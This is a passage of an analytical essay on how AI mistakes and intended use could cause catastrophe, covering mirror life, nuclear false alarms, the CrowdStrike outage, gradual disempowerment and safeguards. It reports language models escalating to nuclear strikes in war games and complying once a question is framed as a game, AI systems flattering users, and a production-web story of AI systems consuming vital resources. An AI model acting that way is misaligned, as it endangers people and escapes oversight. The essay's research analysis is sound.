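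Shah and colleagues also describe how AI could make safety engineering harder. When a system divides a large task among many agents, an agent working on one part may lack information about the goals and limits of the whole, and whatever combines the results may lack information about their weaknesses. They compare this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when senior managers did not take engineers' concerns seriously enough.

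The claim that few settings are this dangerous is probably the strongest of the three. A well-meaning person who makes a few errors can rarely harm thousands of people, let alone a whole society. But software can repeat one error on millions of machines before anyone notices. Companies can also create new dangerous settings, for example by putting an AI agent in charge of a national power grid.

The argument is convincing for most current uses of AI, where a mistake affects few people and somebody can correct it. Shah and colleagues make exceptions for research and for military systems.

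### Research that nobody recognises as dangerous

Shah and colleagues compare an unexpectedly destructive discovery to ice-nine, a form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle* that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. When some of it falls into the sea, the oceans freeze. The comparison is imperfect because the characters who own ice-nine know what it does, whereas in Shah and colleagues' version neither the AI system nor its users know that the discovery is destructive.

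Their real example is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth almost always uses the same one. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such organisms could be very dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria from spreading through people, animals and plants.

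Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) put the ability to make one at least a decade away, but said that scientists had begun early work towards it. Shah and colleagues suggest that without this warning, an AI system doing research might have developed mirror life without understanding the risks.

Specialists recognised the danger of mirror life years before anyone could create it, which is encouraging in one way. But we know about this danger only because somebody recognised it, so the case doesn't show how often people miss such dangers. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* calls the threat avoidable, but only if people have "common knowledge" of it.

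Researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. An article in Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint is not enough, because it would be hard to stop a sufficiently motivated person once the technology existed. Such a person would be misusing the technology. A laboratory that created mirror life without meaning harm might have been innocent before the warning, but would now be reckless.

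AI systems can do far more research now than when Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025. One of their examples of progress was a model that scored among the top 500 US students in a mathematics olympiad qualifier. More capable systems should recognise more dangers, and Shah and colleagues consider greater capability a major way to reduce mistakes. They also define "knows" broadly, so they would class a system that could have predicted the danger as misaligned rather than mistaken.

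However, more research means more chances to miss something. Suppose one project in 100,000 produces a severe danger that nobody recognises. With 1,000 projects a year, this happens about once a century. If AI raises the number to 100,000 a year and makes each project ten times safer, it happens about once a decade.

Faster research would also leave less time for warnings. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of a greater than 50 per cent chance that AI will produce a century of technological progress in ten years. At that pace, the decade between the warning about mirror bacteria and the ability to make them would shrink to about a year. Biology would probably not speed up that much, because cells take time to grow and somebody has to run the experiments. An AI system that only proves theorems or proposes designs can't release anything by itself. The greatest danger is therefore in laboratories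 where AI systems both choose and run the experiments, because people might not learn what a system had made until after it existed.

### How automation can shorten the time to decide

Shah and colleagues' other exception is military AI, because of the high stakes and the competition between countries. Speed adds to the danger. Suppose an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. A country needs eight minutes to detect and confirm the attack, and seven to launch its own missiles before they are hit. That leaves its leaders 15 minutes to decide. If the enemy's missiles arrive in 15 minutes instead, the leaders have no time to decide.

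Automated warning could give leaders more time to decide. But if automation also helps the enemy strike faster, both countries may have less time than before, and each would then have a reason to automate more of the decision.

People can formally keep control of a decision but lose it in practice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that commanders overwhelmed with information may carry out an AI system's advice with minimal deliberation. Some governments might even see an advantage in giving up control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work in which automation could make nuclear threats more credible because it reduced human control.

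### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet command centre signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and a few minutes later that it had launched several more. The data came from a group of early-warning satellites that had formally entered service only nine months earlier.

According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but could not see any launches in the satellites' pictures. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. He doubted that the United States would attack without warning or begin with only a few missiles, and he knew that the new system was unreliable. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected off cloud tops, according to Russia Matters.

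Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association reports that he later described refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. But Podvig thinks the alarm went automatically to the General Staff, the top of the military command, and that Petrov's assessment came after it. He also thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

His main reason is that Soviet strategy did not depend on a quick response. The Soviet Union expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack for it to strike back. In peacetime, its forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command. Even then, commanders would have waited for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but he was not the only safeguard.

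That safeguard may be weaker now. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig notes that the wording may be meant to make attackers less certain and does not prove Russia would launch on a warning alone.

The United States had similar false alarms. In 1979, computers at the US air defence command indicated that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said he was one minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning system. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes another false alarm caused by the failure of a single computer chip.

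None of these systems used modern AI, but all were in ordinary use, and their failures were malfunctions. One benefit of the frequent errors was that operators learned to doubt their equipment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert. Operators at all but one recognised the order as an error.

A more accurate system might therefore be dangerous in a different way. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system would always detect it. If the system also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and operators have seen plenty of false ones. Suppose a better system gives a false alarm once every 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Ten out of 11 alarms are still false, but the officer on duty has probably never seen one and may believe it.

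### Language models in war games

Since 2024, several research groups have tested how language models behave in simulated international crises. Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not tell them they were in a simulation. The study tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began with no conflict.

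All five models escalated early, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace over the two weeks. Nuclear attacks were rare among the four models with safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one, while GPT-3.5 did so about 1.2 times per simulation in the peaceful scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose about 20 per simulation, and once justified an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it."

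Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn that the instructions probably affected the results. All of these models are also several generations old.

Payne used newer models in a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they would do, and then chose an action in secret. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

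| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of simulated crises, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). No AI model chose one of the eight options for making concessions. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only 25 per cent of the time.

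GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have made it look much more cautious than it was.

The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises a rule that Payne added to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. The rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both GPT-5.2's, so the last column of the table is weak evidence of which model is most dangerous. The post also objects that the game rewarded aggression.

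Payne's paper acknowledges that the rule caused both wars. The rule may exaggerate how often accidents happen, but it illustrates a real danger of nuclear threats. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in ten actions is 65 per cent, even if both sides intend to stop short of war.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models show how models behave, not how people would. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because most published work on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely become training data.

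This is a good reason not to use the games to predict human crises. It is less reassuring about models that advise real commanders, because those models learned from much the same texts. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he said models already advise human strategists.

Presenting a decision as a game may also make models more aggressive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the researchers described the same decision as a move in a board game. A military adviser would ask more directly, so a model might refuse, though a military could also train its own model not to.

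The war games are only indirect evidence for Shah and colleagues' exception, which is about mistakes, because these models had accurate information about what nuclear weapons do. The games suggest a different danger, in which two countries each ask a model how to win a crisis and both get aggressive advice.

### When one supplier fails

A failure in a widely used AI model could interrupt many services at once. A similar failure happened in ordinary software on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update with an error that crashed Windows computers.

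CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and stopped it by 05:27, according to TechFinitive's *What caused the CrowdStrike outage and what happens next*. In those 78 minutes, the update disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). Microsoft said the effects were wide because many of the machines belonged to organisations that run critical services, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. Airlines grounded flights, broadcasters went off the air, and hospitals and banks had disruptions.

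The outage shows that defences against attackers do not always stop accidents. CrowdStrike's software was itself such a defence, and customers' computers accepted the update because it came from a supplier they trusted.

Stopping the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. They could not start properly, so staff often had to fix them one at a time. The next day, Microsoft released a recovery tool that ran from a USB drive, TechTarget reports. CrowdStrike eventually restored more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors, according to Tech Monitor.

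Differences in the software that computers ran limited the damage. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, ASIS International notes, and most Windows computers did not use CrowdStrike. The company had about 15 per cent of the market for this kind of security software, while Microsoft had about 40 per cent, according to figures in The Record. If the number of crashes were proportional to market share, the same error at Microsoft would have disabled about 23 million machines. Several White House officials said the outage showed how consolidation in the technology industry could have catastrophic effects.

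A faulty AI model would be easier to replace because most companies use models that run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can restore an earlier version for everyone at once. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to do this after an update made ChatGPT flatter users. But slightly wrong answers are harder to notice than a crashed computer, and might go unnoticed for weeks. By then, hospitals might have given thousands of patients the wrong treatment, and restoring the old model would not undo that.

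Recovery also depends on whether people can manage without the system. An airline can check in passengers by hand for a day if its staff still know how. It will find this harder if it has relied on AI agents for years and no longer employs enough people to do the work.

### A test of severity

Whether a sudden failure could become a catastrophe depends partly on how fast the harm spreads, whether people can undo it, and whether anything outside the process can stop it.

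The speed of a failure matters mainly relative to how quickly people can stop it. A harm that doubles every hour grows 16-fold if people stop it after four hours, but almost 17 million-fold if they need a full day. A safeguard outside the process may be able to act sooner, as the exchange's automatic pause did in the flash crash. It has to be independent, because a safety monitor that runs on the faulty model may fail along with it.

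| Case | How fast would the harm spread? | Could people undo it? | Could anything outside stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-nine reaches the sea (fiction) | Almost at once | No | No |
| Mirror bacteria escape | Perhaps over months or years | Probably not | Uncertain, since natural defences might fail |
| A false alarm leads to a nuclear launch | In about half an hour | No | Yes before the launch, but probably not after it |
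| Two countries follow aggressive AI advice in a crisis | Over hours or days | Not after a nuclear attack | Yes, if leaders question the advice |
| The CrowdStrike outage | In 78 minutes | Mostly, but slowly | Yes, since the supplier stopped the update and other systems kept working |

The CrowdStrike outage spread much faster than mirror bacteria probably would, but it was far less dangerous because people could repair the computers. Whether people can undo the harm therefore seems to matter more than how fast it spreads. This supports Shah and colleagues' view of most mistakes and their two exceptions, since a new organism or a nuclear war may be impossible to reverse.

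Whether a sudden failure would be catastrophic can change even if the AI system stays the same. The 1983 alarm would have been much more dangerous in a country that planned to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. An outage like CrowdStrike's would be much harder to repair if it also cut off the electricity and telephones that repair crews needed.

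## Could ordinary use add up to a catastrophe over years?

An outage does more damage in a country whose hospitals, banks and government are already struggling. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) builds a theory of catastrophe on this point. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. A decisive catastrophe, by contrast, is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, that ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good.

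Suppose a country can survive any shock except the kind that comes once in 200 years. Over 50 years, it has about a 22 per cent chance of facing one. If smaller problems use up so much of its reserves that it can't survive a once-in-20-years shock either, its chance of facing a shock it can't survive rises to 92 per cent, even though shocks are no more frequent.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake news has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

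Much of this is misuse, including the cyberattack and most of the fake news, but the job losses and the unstable automated markets come from ordinary use. A faulty software update could replace the attack without changing the rest of the story much, so an accumulative catastrophe doesn't have to start with an attacker.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the speed at which COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast disruption spreads, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse. No one knows how much accumulated damage would be too much, and Kasirzadeh leaves that question to later research.

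### The production web

Critch and Russell tell a story in *TASRA* that needs no attack and no sudden shock. It begins with software that advises managers.

| Stage | What happens | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful automation | Managers find that the software can do almost all of their own work. Products get cheaper, and life improves in almost every country. | No |
| Competition | Fully automated companies make deals faster and charge less. Companies that insist on keeping human staff go out of business. | No |
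| A closed loop | Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight prefer to trade with others that work as fast as they do. With robotic factories, they can supply one another with everything they need. | No |
| No way back | Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies for basic needs. | Not necessarily |
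| Harm | The companies have no more need to please people. They use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. | Probably |

The early stages require only that companies want to stay in business. At the fourth stage, honest systems that explained their work would make the auditors' job easier, but people would still need the food the companies produce. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. In their best ending, people manage to shut the companies down and then face decades of economic disruption, possibly with famine.

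The final stage is harder to explain without misalignment. By imitating human business leaders, the companies' systems learned to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. A system that can run a mining company surely has enough information to predict that its developer would object to running out of drinking water. If it continues anyway, it is misaligned under Shah and colleagues' broad definition.

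Another reading of the ending is that the systems do exactly what their owners ask, and the owners ask for profit. The damage is then an externality, like ordinary pollution. This reading is less convincing when the air is running out, since the owners breathe it too, and the story barely explains why shareholders and governments let the damage get that bad.

### When nobody needs people's work

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary use could lead to catastrophe through "gradual disempowerment", even if no AI system seizes power. In this process, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and thinking in each.

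The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies pay wages because they need workers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that mostly cooperates. Culture has depended on people too, since a community whose ideas ruined its members would not last long enough to spread those ideas. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and write most of what people read, much of that dependence disappears.

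David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, summarized the political part of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks democracy spread largely because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. He also thinks governments tolerate protests partly because most people have to be at work. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing but free time, he expects governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse.

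Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. For example, a country's large employers might replace most of their staff with AI. The government would then get its money from taxes on a few AI companies, so it would have more to fear from offending them than from disappointing voters. If AI-written news and entertainment gradually persuaded people that human officials are slow and unreliable, the government might hand more decisions to AI systems, and the companies running those systems would earn more.

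But the same connections could also protect people, who start with the votes, the property and the buying power and could use each to defend the others. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that in their accounts feedback loops only make things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real people organise, strike and change their minds about technologies. In the earlier formula, such resistance would lower the loop gain, perhaps enough to stop the process.

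Jedlička's point makes a smooth decline less likely, but he also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself set off major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

### Would owners and voters let it happen?

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a forum post he calls "very rough", Tom Davidson argues that people would keep their economic power even if nobody earned a wage. The owners of companies and data centres would receive the income, and could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, likewise points out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

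Duvenaud answers that owning everything has not always been enough. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once held real power but became figureheads. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. If someone who lives entirely on dividends loses their savings, they have no paycheck to buy food with next month.

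The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks, because they did not lose power quietly. Charles I of England went to war with Parliament and was executed, and later monarchs had good reason to fear the same fate. The aristocracy is a better example, although it lost power to other people with ambitions of their own. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not live off a small share of the machine economy forever.

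If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept 1 per cent of it, they would be ten times richer than now on average, but would have very little say over the other 99 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for an outcome like this, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period roughly like this. The danger comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce again and an acre that supports one family could run millions of digital minds instead.

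Davidson's strongest argument is against the idea that everyone would lose their influence, though he accepts that most people could. A few dozen people lead the main governments and AI companies, and he can't see how they would be disempowered if their AI systems did what they wanted. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

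That is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. For the billions of people outside the few dozen, little would change. But the objection assumes that leaders direct the institutions they lead. A prime minister who tries to reverse a policy that every ministry and large company relies on may find that they personally had little power. An AI system that serves a ministry faithfully could leave the prime minister with even less.

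Some writers doubt that handing over decisions is a loss. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to well-aligned systems that make better decisions than people. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI.

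These replies are somewhat persuasive, since people have always delegated decisions to doctors, civil servants and markets that they barely understand. The risk depends on whether people can take those decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence.

### Time, and good advice

Shah and colleagues observed that slow harms leave plenty of time to respond. Davidson agrees, adding that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. He would therefore leave most of the work until later.

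Having years to respond helps only if people can agree on a response. For example, two rival companies might each be run by people using AI systems. The first tells its systems to make the company as strong as possible. The second gives the same instruction but also requires that its human managers remain in charge. If that requirement slows the second company at all or costs it money, the first tends to win, and the first company's managers may no longer be running it. This could happen even if the managers of both companies saw it coming years ahead.

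The outcome then depends on how many rivals there are and how much each would lose by accepting the condition. Davidson thinks both are manageable because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can impose the same rule on every company within their borders. His reply works better for companies than for countries, since no higher authority can impose a rule on countries. Among armed forces, the loss may also be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink by steps too subtle to detect before commanders have given up their authority.

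Davidson's other hope is that truthful AI assistants would tell leaders where they were heading. Such assistants are quite plausible, but it is less clear whether people would choose them, keep them and listen to them. In the most pessimistic version of the argument he could construct, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who would rather not hear that they are losing control. In this version, most people pick assistants that play down the danger, and when the minority with truthful assistants warn them, they take it as an attack on their status.

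Advice can also turn into something closer to control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a system that can only talk to its user. The system's influence grows as the user stops checking its answers, and those answers affect how quickly the user stops. A safety test before launch measures the system's influence on a user who still checks. It might correctly find that no single answer can do much harm to that user, but a year later the user may have stopped checking.

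Even perfect advice has a limit here. A driver in the gridlocked city whose assistant explains the whole problem is still stuck in traffic.

### What anyone has measured

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is hard to test, partly because its defenders expect the early years to go well. Duvenaud predicts cheaper goods, better services and politicians who seem to represent voters better than before, so rising living standards are not evidence against him. He sees a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But he thinks it most likely that misaligned AI will take over when disempowerment is only partly complete, so even such a disaster would not confirm the gradual argument.

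Better evidence would come from studying whether people can still overrule AI systems, manage without them, and take back tasks they have handed over to them. Some research bears on the first two.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In other cases, users had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word, and some later regretted sending them.

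Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave the moderate and severe cases more thumbs-up than average, which weakens the hope that customers will pick assistants that protect their independence. But the severity ratings measure the risk that one conversation poses to one person, which is very different from the risk of a society losing control of its government. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, including Duvenaud, helped write the gradual disempowerment paper.

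Evidence on dependence comes from people who lose access to a tool. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects several examples. Experienced doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel found 21 per cent fewer once it was switched off. Students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it than students who had not used it. Practising with a version that gave hints instead of answers did not lower scores in this way.

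Park and colleagues turn this into a model of human skill, H, and the share of work that people delegate, D, both between 0 and 1. Skill changes at the rate:

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first equation has two parts, learning and forgetting. Learning requires practice and goes faster for people who already know something. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating.

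In simulations, people's skill dropped abruptly once the AI came close to matching a human expert. People kept at least 80 per cent of their skill when the AI was less than 80 per cent as capable as an expert, about 16 per cent when it was 90 per cent as capable, and less than 5 per cent when it was 95 per cent as capable. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI left them with 92 per cent more skill than they had without the rule.

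There is little evidence for the predicted cliff. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate in each field from a single measurement, so the model was almost certain to match it. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation, but scores can fall for many other reasons. By their measure, GPT-4 passed the critical level of about 85 per cent in March 2023. If they are right, jobs that rely heavily on such models should already show sharp losses of skill, which researchers could check.

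They also describe the loss as nearly irreversible, but their learning equation implies that skills can be recovered more easily than that. If people stopped delegating completely, going from no skill to half would take only about twice as long as going from half to 90 per cent. In the model, and probably in life, the bigger obstacle is that people who have lost a skill keep delegating.

Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. It would matter much more if civil servants could no longer tell whether an AI system's budget made sense. Neither study measures whether a whole ministry or company could go back to making its own decisions. A direct test would be to have a ministry or company work without AI for one week each year and see whether that week gets harder over time.

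Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison for the argument about states, because their governments depend less on taxing people's work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need for taxpayers' money, although Norway still needs its people's work. If governments funded mainly by AI taxes kept leaving office when they lost elections, that would be strong evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, while a government that stopped holding elections once it no longer needed workers would support it.

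### Foreseen by everyone, chosen by no one

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. That description fits harm from intended use, but parts of the stories don't fit that category. If the few dozen people at the top deliberately used AI to shut everyone else out, that would be misuse. The last stage of the production web is probably misalignment. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions all either depend on misalignment or end with a few people holding power.

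His claim depends partly on what "aligned" means. Shah and colleagues judge alignment by what the developer intended, and a system that helps a government cut spending on people it no longer needs may be doing what its developer and users want. Davidson accepts that power can also become concentrated in a few hands without anyone seizing it, if the owners let competition take its course. Both cases count as harm from intended use as long as everyone else's loss of influence is an unintended side effect.

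People have published detailed warnings about the side effect, so on the legal scale a company that reads them and carries on looks reckless at best. But it has an excuse that the navigation company that launched despite its simulation did not. The navigation company could have kept the ambulances moving by waiting, whereas a company that stops automating alone loses its customers to a rival, and the result is much the same. That excuse is weaker if the company also lobbies against a rule that would bind its rivals, because it is then helping to maintain the pressure it complains of.

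## Which safeguards and laws apply when nobody misused the system?

A rule that binds all competitors lets a company be careful without losing customers to less careful rivals. Few such rules cover harm from intended use, and AI developers have built most of their safety tools for other dangers.

### What the usual tools miss

To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor for attempts to get around the refusals, and restrict the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Shah and colleagues describe these measures as ways to block bad actors, but there are no bad actors in the gridlocked city. Developers also test their protections by having a team try to misuse the model, but the team would probably miss the gridlock because it appears only when a hundred thousand people use the product as intended.

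Tools against misalignment depend on finding out what the system knows. In Shah and colleagues' example, an overseer asks an AI system to describe the main side effects of its plan. If the system hides something, the overseer could in principle find signs of this in its internal calculations. But, as Shah and colleagues concede, even an honest answer will leave out a side effect that the system doesn't know about.

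Some safeguards against misuse and misalignment also help here. An agent with access to only one database can't damage the others by mistake. Alignment research could also make new rules easier to follow. If a city required route finders to keep the roads around hospitals clear, developers would need a reliable way to train them to do it.

### Bans, shields and stages

When making AI more capable is not enough to prevent mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and introducing it in stages.

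A ban on extreme-stakes uses would restrict few uses of AI if there are few settings where a handful of well-meant actions can cause severe harm. In a 2024 statement, the leaders of the United States and China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, and a commander who approved an AI system's recommendation after ten seconds' thought would arguably comply with it.

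A shield is a separate system that checks each action an AI system proposes and stops any unsafe ones. Google used this approach, among others, with an AI system that cooled a data centre. The AI system could look for ways to save electricity, while the shield kept conditions within safe limits. Shields work well when engineers know the limits, but nobody could write a rule against making ice-nine without knowing that such a substance was possible.

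A shield can also miss harm that builds up from many small actions. Suppose a street can carry 1,000 cars an hour. A shield that checks each route recommendation separately will approve all of them, because one more car makes almost no difference. The shield needs a running total to enforce the limit, and if five companies send drivers down that street, the total must include cars from all five.

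Introducing AI in stages, as makers of self-driving cars have done, helps most when harm shows up quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of them first and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000.

Staged release is less reliable when harm appears only after most people have adopted a system, as with the navigation services in Rome. The company has to keep measuring as adoption grows, and it may not know the total across all companies. For example, if three companies each stop at 30 per cent of drivers, with no overlap, 90 per cent of the city's drivers are using a route finder.

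Another option is to have a person approve risky actions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes independent approval for high-risk actions by AI agents, along with logs that nobody can alter. It suggests planting errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, approval can become a formality. For instance, doctors reviewed many of the hospital software's scores but corrected little of its bias. In finance, Breeden thinks relying on a person to check everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic".

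### Different models, and a record of what happened

If everyone's system makes the same mistake, using more varied systems should help. Differences in software limited the CrowdStrike outage, but differences between models only slightly reduced errors when groups of models voted. Variety also has a drawback if some firms have to use a worse model. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of its AI advisory group thought agents' speed and shared dependencies could make firms fail together even if their models differed.

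Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to assess how much they depend on a few technology suppliers. This mostly protects against outages. A bank with a backup plan for losing its AI model can still take the same advice as every other bank while the model is working.

Incident reporting can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice, if people know what to report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and an incident can count as serious without a malfunction. But a hospital that records a late ambulance has no obvious reason to connect it with a navigation app. To find the connection, someone would have to start with the late ambulances and trace the cause.

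Financial regulators investigating the flash crash published preliminary findings within two weeks, but didn't publish their full findings until 30 September 2010, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's list of its reports. The SEC later required a consolidated audit trail, a single record that lets regulators follow orders across US share and options markets.

### What changed after the flash crash

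US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, or automatic trading halts, after the Dow fell 22.6 per cent on one day in October 1987. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, explains why the circuit breakers did not halt trading in the 2010 flash crash. The Dow fell about 9 per cent, less than the 10 per cent needed to trigger the first halt. That trigger also stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund began to sell.

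Regulators and exchanges then revised the halts and added other limits:

| Safeguard | How it works | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% | The old halts did not apply |
| Price bands for single shares | Nobody can trade a share too far from its average price over the past five minutes; if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes | Accenture traded at one cent |
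| Ban on placeholder offers | Dealers can't post absurd prices that they never expect anyone to accept | Apple traded at almost $100,000 |
| Pre-trade checks | Brokers must block orders that look mistaken or exceed a financial limit | A faulty program can send orders faster than staff can react |

For most large companies' shares, the band is 5 per cent above and below the average for most of the day, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* and later SEC research. The bands replaced an earlier rule that paused trading only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause.

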